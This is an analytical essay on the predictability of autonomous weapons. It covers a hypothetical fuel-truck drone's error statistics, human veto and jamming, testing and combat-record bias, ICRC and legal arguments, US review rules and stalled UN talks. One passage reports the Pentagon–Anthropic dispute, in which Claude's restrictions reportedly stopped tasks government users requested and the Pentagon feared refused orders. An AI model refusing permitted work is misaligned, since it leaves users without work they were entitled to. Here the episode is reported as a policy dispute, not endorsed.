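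Armed forces can also keep civilians away by declaring exclusion zones at sea and in the air, and by putting up barriers and warning signs on land. SIPRI notes that signs and fences around minefields proved ineffective at protecting civilians, and that states banned anti-personnel mines in 1997.

A commander cannot close a road behind enemy lines to civilians but can choose when to use the weapon. At three in the morning, there might be only 10 civilian trucks on the road. But if darkness raised the error rate per truck from 1 to 6 per cent, the chance of at least one error would be 46 per cent, and the benefit of lighter traffic would be gone. This is a good reason to accept Blanchard and colleagues' view that any such safeguard requires assessors to re-evaluate the overall risk.

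### Recall, veto and self-deactivation

An operator can recall a launched weapon, ordering it to abandon its mission, or veto a single attack. Both need a working data link, a person who notices the problem and enough time to act. According to SIPRI, the delay between a user's decision and the weapon's response can range from milliseconds to minutes.

The fuel truck drone flies 25 metres a second, so a dive that starts 200 metres from a truck takes eight seconds. A supervisor who takes five seconds to recognise a milk tanker, over a link with a two-second delay, has one second to spare. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* suggests that armed forces may need to design and use autonomous systems so that they operate at human speed. For example, the drone could circle for 20 seconds before diving, although the truck's crew might use the time to hide or shoot it down.

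If the enemy jams the link, the supervisor can no longer veto an attack, and the drone attacks anyway. A drone that needs approval for each attack will not attack when the link is jammed, because no approval can reach it. Requiring approval is therefore much safer than relying on a veto where jamming is likely. A weapon that truly depends on human approval is no longer autonomous, but SIPRI warns that a weapon may be autonomous in effect if people approve its choices without scrutiny.

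Links can also fail intermittently. Suppose a supervisor stops nine out of ten errors when the link works. If it works 70 per cent of the time, the supervisor stops 63 per cent of errors, and the chance of a wrong strike among 10 civilian trucks falls from about 10 per cent to about 3.5 per cent. If it works only 20 per cent of the time, the chance is still about 8 per cent. The second case may be more realistic, because an enemy is likely to put jammers near the trucks it wants to protect.

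Even without a communications link, the drone can disarm itself, return or self-destruct when it leaves its area, reaches its time limit or detects a malfunction. False satellite signals can defeat the area limit, but they don't affect a simple timer. If the timer starts at launch and runs for six minutes, the drone cannot get more than nine kilometres away, however the enemy interferes with its navigation. None of these triggers helps if the drone misclassifies a milk tanker as a military truck with high confidence while inside its area and time limit, because it detects no malfunction.

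Good supervision also takes a lot of people. SIPRI cites a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke that calls for one person per vehicle, one per payload, and one safety officer, so ten drones with one payload each would need 21 people. Supervisors can also trust a machine too little. SIPRI says operators who have seen many false alarms may ignore correct information, and gives the destruction of Iran Air 655 as an example.

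### Updating the estimate

Once a weapon is in service, its users can compare its behaviour with the forecast. After 300 trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 per cent. If there has been one failure, the bound is the rate *F* at which a run of 300 trials would contain at most one failure only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − F)³⁰⁰ + 300F(1 − F)²⁹⁹ = 0.05

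The bound is now about 1.6 per cent. To get it back to 1 per cent, the users would need another 173 trials without a failure.

For an observer with no prior opinion, the single failure doubles the estimated chance of failure on the next trial, from 0.33 to 0.66 per cent.

The cause of the failure may matter more than either figure. Suppose each trial used a different truck, and the one the classifier misidentified was the only one with a green tarpaulin. The classifier may misidentify every truck with one. In a district where a third of the trucks have green tarpaulins, the error rate could be above 30 per cent. Engineers might retrain the network to correct this, but they couldn't then discard the failure and claim 299 trials without error, because those trials tested the old version.

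A move to a new theatre raises the same problem. Suppose a drone has completed 300 trials without a failure in the north of a country and 20 in the south. The upper bound on its failure rate in the south is 0.9 per cent if the northern trials are fully relevant there, and 14 per cent if they are irrelevant. An assessor might count each northern trial as a tenth of a southern one, which gives the equivalent of 50 trials and a bound of about 6 per cent. That fraction is a judgement about how similar the two places are, and 20 trials are too few to check it. A cautious army would start again with tight limits in the south and relax them as it gathers evidence there.

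### Records, incident reports and a rule for suspension

SIPRI includes a phase after use in which people assess a weapon's effects and draw lessons. For the fuel truck drone, they would need the last picture before the dive, the classifier's scores, the software version, the time, the position and the limits in force. Since the drone destroys itself, it has to transmit these data before impact, or another drone has to film the strike. To calculate an error rate per truck, assessors also need to know how many trucks the drone passed without attacking.

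Incident reports should cover near misses as well as wrong strikes. If a supervisor vetoes an attack on a milk tanker, nobody is hurt, but the classifier has made the same mistake as in a fatal strike.

An army must also decide in advance how many failures will ground the weapon. Suppose it suspends a drone after two wrong strikes within the first 100 flights. If the true rate of wrong strikes is 5 per cent per flight, the army will ground the drone 96 per cent of the time. If the rate is an acceptable 1 per cent, it will still ground the drone 26 per cent of the time. Waiting for a third wrong strike reduces these false alarms to 8 per cent, but the army then grounds the drone with the 5 per cent rate only 88 per cent of the time, and more people may die before it does. An army should choose between such rules before an offensive, while it isn't yet relying on the drones.

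### Why the combat record is biased

Wartime users don't see a random sample of results. Suppose a drone makes 200 strikes, of which 180 are correct and 20 are wrong. The army learns the outcome of 80 per cent of the correct strikes, because it was already watching many of the military trucks the drone hit, but of only 20 per cent of the wrong ones. It therefore records 144 correct strikes and 4 wrong ones, and calculates an error rate of 2.7 per cent instead of the true 10 per cent. Recording more strikes in the same way would reduce the statistical uncertainty but wouldn't correct this bias.

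This difficulty was extreme in the Bakhmut test, where the operators could inspect the area only afterwards. They reported about three hits from ten drones. Several drones may have hit the same truck, or some may have hit nothing, and a search of the area could miss a wounded person who had left. Сизов adds that it is unclear how well the drones chose targets compared with human pilots.

Losses also bias the records. If the enemy shoots down most of the drones that approach well-defended roads, the surviving records will come mainly from less defended places. The enemy may also recover the wreckage, and so may know more about a drone's failure than the side that launched it. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia carried unencrypted object-recognition code, which helped Ukrainian investigators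 work out how it operated. Encrypting the code would prevent outsiders from learning this from the wreckage.

Armed forces also have reasons to keep failures secret, and the figures they do publish may be of little use to an assessor. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine puts the mission success rate of interceptor drones, which destroy other drones in the air, at more than 60 per cent. This rate is useful for planning air defence, but an interceptor that misses and one that hits a friendly aircraft both count as failures. If one flight in 250 endangered a friendly aircraft, the rate would hardly change.

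Even a complete record would go out of date as the enemy adapted. The ICRC considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime, partly because enemies exploit their weaknesses.

### Staged introduction in Ukraine

Ukraine is a recent example of an army automating parts of an attack while leaving the choice of target to a person. *Next-generation interceptors*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence in 2026, describes a drone that automates 95 per cent of the process of intercepting a Shahed, a type of long-range attack drone. An operator tracks the targets, selects one and orders the attack. The interceptor then flies to the target, identifies it and attacks it without further help. After successful combat tests in the Kharkiv region, the ministry began to expand the interceptor's use.

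Because a person selects each Shahed, the interceptor is not an autonomous weapon under the definition used here. Human selection and targets with no people on board make it a cautious first stage. But Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line* reports that the system went from prototype to combat in less than a year. A few successes are weak evidence of reliability. Five successes in five attempts, for example, would rule out only success rates below 55 per cent.

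The Bakhmut test skipped the intermediate stages and went straight to unsupervised attacks on people. Kokhanovskyy's company, whose drones flew in the test, has not repeated it, according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 interceptors that needs a human only at the last step, "for now", as Small Wars Journal puts it. Tom's Hardware reports that officials were discussing with defence companies whether to relax Ukraine's ban on drones that autonomously carry out the final targeting of humans.

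More than 100 companies can also train their software on combat footage of aerial targets from Brave1 Dataroom, a data service backed by the Ukrainian government. This should help the software recognise drones in bad weather or at night. To decide whether to move to the next stage, an army still needs a record of what each weapon attacked and whether the attack was right.

An army could collect much of that evidence before it allowed any autonomous strikes. It could run the fuel truck drone's classifier on piloted reconnaissance drones and record which trucks the classifier would have selected as targets, though people would still have to check what each truck really was. Fifty flights that each passed 60 civilian trucks would provide 3,000 trials. If the trials were independent and the classifier made no mistakes, this would put its error rate below about 0.1 per cent. The same trucks would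 probably appear on many flights, which would weaken the evidence, but it would at least come from the roads where the drone would be used.

The next stage could be strikes that need approval, followed by strikes that a supervisor can veto. Unsupervised strikes would come last, and only in areas without civilians. The army would need to set a required number of trials and a maximum number of failures for each stage. Without these limits, it would only be introducing the functions one after another.

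### Do tight limits defeat the purpose?

Armed forces want autonomy largely because of jamming and speed. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* reports that manufacturers have begun to fit attack drones with jammers, and that some Russian attack drones now fly at 500 to 600 kilometres an hour. At that speed, a drone covers about a kilometre and a half while an operator thinks for ten seconds. Requiring a person to approve every correction to an interceptor's course would make the interceptor nearly useless. Conroy (2024), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, also notes that armed forces generally don't want unreasonable limits on their options.

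The objection is serious for the fuel truck drone, whose main advantage is that it can search for trucks when nobody knows where they are. If a military truck is equally likely to be anywhere in the 25 square kilometres, a search of four square kilometres has only a 16 per cent chance of including it. The expected number of misidentified civilian trucks falls in the same proportion, from 0.6 to about 0.1. To have the same chance of finding the military truck as before, the army would have to search about six areas of that size, which would return the total risk to civilians to roughly its original level. A smaller area improves the balance between military gain and civilian harm only if the commander has some idea where the military trucks are, or where the civilian ones are not.

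Defenders of limits can point to the automated defences that have protected ships and vehicles for decades. Conroy cites ship-defence guns as evidence that autonomous weapons can be highly reliable within a narrow range of lawful behaviours. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* argues that the limits it wants states to adopt in a treaty are in line with current military practice. Civilian industry also accepts strict limits on autonomous machines. ICRC (2019) mentions standards for industrial robots, autopilots and self-driving cars that cover human supervision, deactivation and operating conditions.

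These examples show that autonomy can still be useful under limits, but in most of them the limits hardly interfere with the weapon's job. A ship's gun doesn't have to search for its targets, whereas searching is the fuel truck drone's main purpose.

One compromise, based on the Ukrainian interceptor, is for a person to choose the target and the drone to complete the attack. Smith's *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* describes systems that can already do this under jamming. An army could use the same method against fuel trucks if a piloted drone found them first. The army would keep much of the protection against jamming but give up the unsupervised search, so it could not attack trucks that no person had found.

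## How much unpredictability the law and states accept

Even if a commander confines the fuel truck drone to four square kilometres and six minutes, it has a 12 per cent chance of mistaking a civilian truck for a military one. The law of war sets no numerical limit on this kind of risk for any weapon, so people who want to regulate autonomous weapons have to argue about how much uncertainty its general rules allow.

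### The Red Cross argument

The ICRC's argument begins with the ban on indiscriminate attacks in Article 51 of Additional Protocol I. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Wood, 2025) lists the three main kinds: attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, attacks that use a weapon or method that cannot be directed at one, and attacks that use a weapon or method whose effects cannot be limited as the protocol requires. An attacker must therefore be able to direct a weapon and limit its effects.

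Both require foresight if nobody chooses the target after launch. A soldier directs a rifle by aiming it, but the user of the fuel truck drone can choose only its target profile, area and hours. To direct it at military trucks, the user must predict which choices will lead it to hit them. The proportionality rule also requires a forecast, because it concerns the civilian harm that an attack "may be expected to cause". A commander who has no idea what the drone will hit cannot weigh that harm against the military advantage.

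In 2021 the ICRC concluded that states should expressly rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons, notably because of their indiscriminate effects. In a passage that Blanchard and colleagues quote, it recommended prohibiting weapons designed or used in such a way that their effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained".

In its 2026 legal paper, the ICRC applied similar reasoning to individual attacks and said it expects commanders to satisfy themselves, before activating a weapon, that every strike it might make would be lawful. In November, after states had failed to agree on treaty negotiations, the ICRC repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control", Jurist reported.

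The first premise is treaty law. The second also seems right, but it shows only that an attacker needs some foresight, so whether a particular weapon should be illegal depends on what "sufficiently" means.

The premises also don't justify the word "explained" in the ICRC's test. Suppose testers found that the drone misidentified one civilian truck in 10,000 on the roads where the army will use it, but nobody could say which features the classifier relied on. A commander could direct this drone and limit its effects, yet it might still fail the test. An explanation would become valuable if the army moved the drone somewhere new, which is a reason to treat it as evidence for a forecast rather than as a separate condition.

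### A cut-off on a continuous scale

Blanchard and colleagues object that predictability comes in degrees, so weapons don't divide neatly into predictable and unpredictable ones. They think this shows the need for a way to assess predictability, not that the ICRC's standard should be rejected. Such a method could then support a "two-tier" treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and restricts the others.

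Legislators often set limits on things that have no natural cut-off. Most countries, for example, have a legal limit for the alcohol in a driver's blood. They could choose it by looking at how often drivers crash at different levels, and two police officers who test the same driver should get about the same reading. A weapon's unpredictability has no natural cut-off either, but measurements of it depend much more on who is forecasting and in which situations, so a treaty that set a limit would have to specify both.

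A limit on unpredictability that ignored harm would also prohibit the wrong uses, because the fuel truck drone can be least predictable where there is nobody it could kill. Existing legal duties already prohibit many attacks that will predictably kill civilians, so a new rule on predictability would mainly matter where nobody can tell whether civilians are in danger.

### A duty on the commander or a ban on the weapon

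Wood accepts that autonomous weapons make mistakes, but argues that the principle of distinction regulates attacks and the people who order them. If an anti-tank weapon sometimes mistakes construction vehicles for tanks, some uses of it may be unlawful, but that does not make the weapon itself unlawful. Using it near construction vehicles may be lawful if destroying the tanks is important enough and the attacker has no weapon that discriminates better.

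Wood's main example is an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians inside and a few dozen more in the office building next door. The attacker can drop a precision-guided bomb, which would kill everyone in the command centre, or send in a small armed drone that recognises uniforms and guns. The drone sometimes mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols, so the attacker expects it to kill three to five civilians. Wood assumes that up to 20 civilian deaths would be proportionate. Wood argues that if the bomb is lawful, the drone must be too, and that the duty to minimise civilian harm may oblige the attacker to use the drone.

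Critics might object that the bomb kills civilians who happen to be near the target, whereas the drone picks them out and shoots them. Wood answers that a drone has no intentions and cannot "attack" in the legal sense. The attacker directs both weapons at the command centre and knows that either will probably kill civilians.

The example depends on the attacker knowing that the drone will kill three to five civilians. Suppose instead that the drone will kill four civilians and the bomb eight, but that the drone might also stray into the office building and kill another 30 people. The drone's expected death toll is higher than the bomb's once the chance of this exceeds about 13 per cent (4 + 0.13 × 30 ≈ 8). An attacker who cannot tell whether the chance is 1 or 30 per cent does not know which weapon is the better choice under the law. Wood's argument therefore works well against a ban on weapons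 that make predictable mistakes, which are not the weapons that the ICRC called unpredictable.

The two positions overlap because both consider how a weapon is used. Wood thinks commanders should ask whether a weapon is "predictable enough for a particular mission", and that less predictable weapons will have fewer lawful uses. The ICRC's proposal covers weapons that people use in an unpredictable way as well as those they design that way. They still disagree about designs so unpredictable that hardly any lawful use is left. An army could lawfully use such a weapon on an empty stretch of sea, and a ban would rule that out. But an army that owns the weapon may use it over a town when it is losing a battle, and a ban would make that less likely.

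Wood also cites the Rendulic rule, from a war crimes trial after the Second World War. It requires courts to judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time, so an honest forecast that turns out wrong isn't a crime. The rule is fair to commanders, but it could reward ignorance. If nobody has tested the drone on local trucks, the commander has no figure that would make the launch look reckless. The duty to do everything feasible to verify targets partly solves this problem, if it also covers finding out how the weapon behaves before using it.

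### Shells and soldiers are uncertain too

All weapons are uncertain to some extent. Wood points out that an artillery shell or a guided missile can drift unforeseeably off course after launch, and regards an autonomous weapon's behaviour after launch as fundamentally similar. The law also accepts that some attackers know little about whom they are hitting. An infantryman clearing a trench may be able to see that an enemy is too badly wounded to fight, but the pilot of a fast jet usually can't, and the law does not hold the pilot to the infantryman's standard.

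Defenders of the ICRC's position can reply that armies have measured how widely their shells scatter, whereas nobody has measured a classifier's errors in a place where it has never been used. For example, suppose that a shell has a well-measured 10 per cent chance of harming civilians, and that a drone has one chance in six of having a flaw that makes it harm civilians on 60 per cent of flights. Without the flaw, the drone never harms them. Its overall chance of harming civilians on a single flight is also 10 per cent.

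The expected result of a single launch is the same for a shell and a drone. But 100 shells can be expected to produce between about 4 and 16 harmful strikes, while 100 drones will produce either none or about 60. A commander can therefore judge whether the total harm from 100 shells would be excessive, but ordering 100 drones is a single large gamble on which of the two outcomes occurs.

The army could reduce the risk by sending five drones and inspecting the results. A flawed drone design would have only a 1 per cent chance of harming nobody in five flights. The lack of measurement is therefore a strong argument against launching many drones at once, but a weaker one against a small trial where the army can see what the drones hit.

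The comparison with soldiers is harder to assess because armies don't test how often soldiers misidentify civilians in unfamiliar towns. Anyone who claims that a drone is at least as predictable as the alternative should have to measure the drone about as well as the alternative has been measured.

### Risk appetite and what is reasonably practicable

Even with perfect measurements, someone would have to decide how much risk to accept. Blanchard and colleagues use the term "risk appetite" for the amount of risk a community is willing to take in pursuit of its aims. They set thresholds by combining this appetite with the size of the risk, taken from an assessment such as their risk matrix. A weapon might then be broadly acceptable, acceptable under some conditions or completely unacceptable, and the rules for it could range from a voluntary code of conduct to a prohibition.

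They compare this with the principle in British safety regulation that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Regulators prohibit risks above an upper limit and mostly leave alone those below a lower limit. Between the limits, an operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Suppose a government set the upper limit at a 10 per cent chance of a wrong strike per flight and the lower limit at 0.1 per cent (both figures are invented). The army could not launch the fuel truck drone at a 12 per cent chance. If the commander chose an area with only five civilian trucks, the chance would fall to 4.9 per cent, which is between the limits, so the army would have to look for further reductions. It would have to fit a $500 camera that halved the error rate and cut the chance to 2.5 per cent. It could refuse to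 pay $100,000 per flight for a further measure that reduced the chance from 2.5 to 2.4 per cent.

The principle resembles the duty to take all feasible precautions, but it sets an upper limit on risk that applies however expensive further safety would be. It comes from industries in which an outside regulator can inspect a plant and shut it down. In war, the army that would pay for a safeguard usually decides whether it is practicable, and the people on the road bear most of the risk if the army is wrong.

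### Alexy's Weight Formula

To make the trade-off explicit, Blanchard and colleagues borrow a formula that the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy devised for cases in which two legal principles conflict. In simplified notation, it is

W = (I × A₁) / (C × A₂)

For an autonomous weapon, *I* is how seriously its use would interfere with a principle such as distinction, and *C* is how important its use is, in the situation at hand, for a competing interest such as national security. *A₁* and *A₂* are the general weights that the community gives to the principle and the interest. In Alexy's scheme, a ratio above 1 means that the principle should prevail, so a high ratio indicates a low tolerance for the weapon's risk.

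Suppose an assessor scores each factor 1 (light), 2 (moderate) or 4 (serious). The scores here are invented. On roads full of civilian tankers, the fuel truck drone interferes seriously with distinction (*I* = 4), and destroying the military trucks would be moderately important (*C* = 2). If the community gives both distinction and national security the highest general weight (4), the ratio is (4 × 4) / (2 × 4) = 2, and the commander should not launch. If the roads are almost empty and the interference is light, the ratio is (1 × 4) / (2 × 4) = 0.5, and the launch is acceptable.

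The choice of scale can reverse the answer even when the assessor's four judgements stay the same. For example, an assessor might judge the interference light, the general weight of distinction serious, and the other two factors moderate. On a scale of 1, 2 and 3, the ratio is (1 × 3) / (2 × 2) = 0.75, which favours launching. Blanchard and colleagues mention a sequence of 0, 2, 4 and 16. With 2, 4 and 16 for light, moderate and serious, the ratio becomes (2 × 16) / (4 × 4) = 2, which favours holding back. Scoring the competing interest as 0 would also mean dividing by zero.

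### Who would choose the numbers

Blanchard and colleagues decline to assign numerical values to the principles because there is no established regulation or consensus on the risk levels of autonomous weapons, and people may regard any numbers as arbitrary. The example with two scales suggests that they are right to be cautious. They also concede that a principle's general weight is often impossible to infer, in which case the concrete circumstances have to count for more.

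Some comparisons need no weights. Blanchard and colleagues mention Pareto superiority, under which one option beats another if it is better in at least one respect and worse in none. Wood's small drone would beat the bomb by this test if it killed as many enemy soldiers and fewer civilians. But a commander can't use the test to choose between launching a drone and leaving the trucks alone, because one option is better for the army and the other is better for civilians.

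For the harder cases, Blanchard and colleagues want a forum of armed forces, civilian populations and humanitarian organisations to decide how much risk the international community will accept. They acknowledge that the relevant community is harder to define internationally than within one country. A national safety regulator mostly limits risks to its own country's citizens, who can vote out the government. The civilians on the roads where the fuel truck drone operates live in enemy territory, and the attacking government does not answer to them. A forum without people from places where civilians have lived under drones would probably accept more risk than one that included them.

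### Duties that attackers may not trade away

A lawyer could object that commanders may not weigh distinction against military benefit at all. Blanchard and colleagues follow Alexy in treating legal principles as requirements to achieve something as far as circumstances allow. That describes the duty to minimise civilian harm quite well, but the ban on making civilians the object of attack applies however important the mission is.

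The formula does allow such an exception. Suppose that, in the example of the roads full of tankers, a government rates the mission as serious instead of moderate and gives distinction only a moderate general weight. The ratio falls from 2 to (4 × 2) / (4 × 4) = 0.5, and the launch becomes acceptable even though the drone and the roads are the same. Blanchard and colleagues say a low ratio means willingness to sacrifice a principle but never to eliminate it, though nothing in the formula enforces that limit.

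Their examples of competing interests, national security and strategic deterrence, also fit poorly with the proportionality rule, which lets commanders count only the "concrete and direct military advantage" they expect from an attack. If destroying three fuel trucks is expected to delay an assault by a day, a commander can count that delay, but not the general value of having a feared drone fleet.

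The formula is easier to defend as a tool for writing new rules. Existing law already tolerates some risk of honest mistakes, since attackers must do what is feasible to verify a target but need not be certain. Diplomats deciding how much verification to demand from autonomous weapons could reasonably consider both deterrence and civilian safety, as long as they don't permit anything that existing law forbids. A commander who used the formula to decide whether to obey that law would be misusing the formula.

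### What states require of a new weapon

States that have joined Additional Protocol I must review the legality of every new weapon under Article 36. Each state does this itself, by its own method, and does not have to publish the result. Two states could therefore examine the same drone, accept different error rates and both comply. Blanchard and colleagues note that some people have proposed using Article 36 to enforce rules on autonomous weapons, but doubt that it is suitable at present because it has too little content.

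The United States has not ratified the protocol and reviews weapons under its own rules. For autonomous weapons, the main one is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, the directive does not prohibit autonomous weapons. Designers must build each weapon so that its users can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise this judgement by deciding where, when and how to use the weapon, without having to control it manually or approve each strike.

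Developers must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. It must also finish its attacks within the time and area its users intended. If it cannot, it has to stop or ask an operator for further input. The fuel truck drone has no data link, so it could only stop, and it would not stop if it misidentified a target with high confidence.

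The Pentagon must retest a weapon if its operating state changes, for example through machine learning. Designers must "minimize the probability and consequences of failures", but the briefing mentions no maximum probability. In that respect, the American rule resembles the British principle, but without the upper limit. The American requirement for an "appropriate" level of human judgement is as open to interpretation as the ICRC's "sufficiently". The US government has defended this flexibility by arguing that the right level varies with the weapon, the type of warfare and the function within the weapon.

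Senior officials make the final judgement. Three of them, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must do so again before troops receive it. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this review in cases of "urgent military need", when an army is also most likely to use a weapon in untested conditions. Congress has responded by requiring the Pentagon to report each waiver. The Pentagon must also notify Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive, and report every year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

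The directive does not apply to mines, which count as autonomous weapons under the ICRC's definition.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, disagreed openly about whether current AI is reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and the Pentagon asked it to allow all lawful uses of its models. Anthropic was willing to relax its terms but refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

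In its statement on the dispute, Anthropic said that fully autonomous weapons might be critical for national defence, but that today's most advanced AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power them. It said that it had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving the systems' reliability, and that the Pentagon had not accepted. Anthropic was therefore arguing for a reliability threshold rather than a permanent ban.

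The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and excluded Claude from its systems. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld this by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon had enough grounds to doubt that it could depend on Claude in military operations, because of the model's built-in restrictions and the open disagreement over the contract (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) adds that the restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks government users had requested.

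Anthropic feared that a weapon running on its model would attack the wrong people, while the Pentagon feared that the model would refuse an order or that Anthropic would interfere. Either kind of failure would make a weapon harder to predict, but a test for one would not reveal the other, since a model that never refuses an order might still mistake a milk tanker for a military truck.

The judges ruled on procurement law and did not decide whether AI models are reliable enough to select targets. The majority wrote that the president and the secretary of war must determine "how best to balance the competing risks". Blanchard and colleagues, by contrast, want an international forum. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, did not think that a contractor's open enforcement of restrictions was the kind of risk the law was meant to cover.

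The litigation continues. In August a federal district judge ruled against the government over a parallel designation, and that ruling remained in effect after the appeal. In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the company had requested a rehearing. In November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree to rehear the case.

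Little public evidence exists to test Anthropic's claim. As of April 2026, the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon. The claim also concerns large general-purpose models, so it has little bearing on a small image classifier trained to recognise trucks.

Any assessment of reliability will also need to be repeated often. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority noted that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon can't rely on systems that "remain trapped in amber". If the Pentagon put such a model into a weapon, each new version could behave differently from the one it had tested.

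### The UN talks

States at the UN have agreed on very little about unpredictability in autonomous weapons. The expert group's 2019 guiding principle calls for risk assessments and mitigation measures at every stage from design to deployment, but it does not specify a method or an acceptable level of risk. A state could therefore comply even if its assessment found that a drone had a 45 per cent chance of a wrong strike and it deployed the drone after only slightly reducing the search area.

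In September 2026 the group adopted a report on autonomous weapons. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls the report "heavily watered-down" and blames both countries for weakening it. Two months later, the states that belong to the UN convention on conventional weapons met in Geneva to decide what to do next. A clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

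The convention works by consensus, so a majority was not enough. Jurist reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons. According to Løvold, at about two in the morning on the last night, the draft called for states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three the diplomats had changed the first to "elaborate" and deleted the second.

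The deleted words matter for the ICRC's standard because that standard would prohibit weapons whose effects are not predictable enough. The expert group can still discuss a prohibition, and its new mandate runs through 2027 and 2028. States will decide whether the text should be legally binding only after the group has finished drafting it.

The Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Under the consensus rule, any of the convention's 128 member states can still block a limit on unpredictability that its own weapons would not meet.
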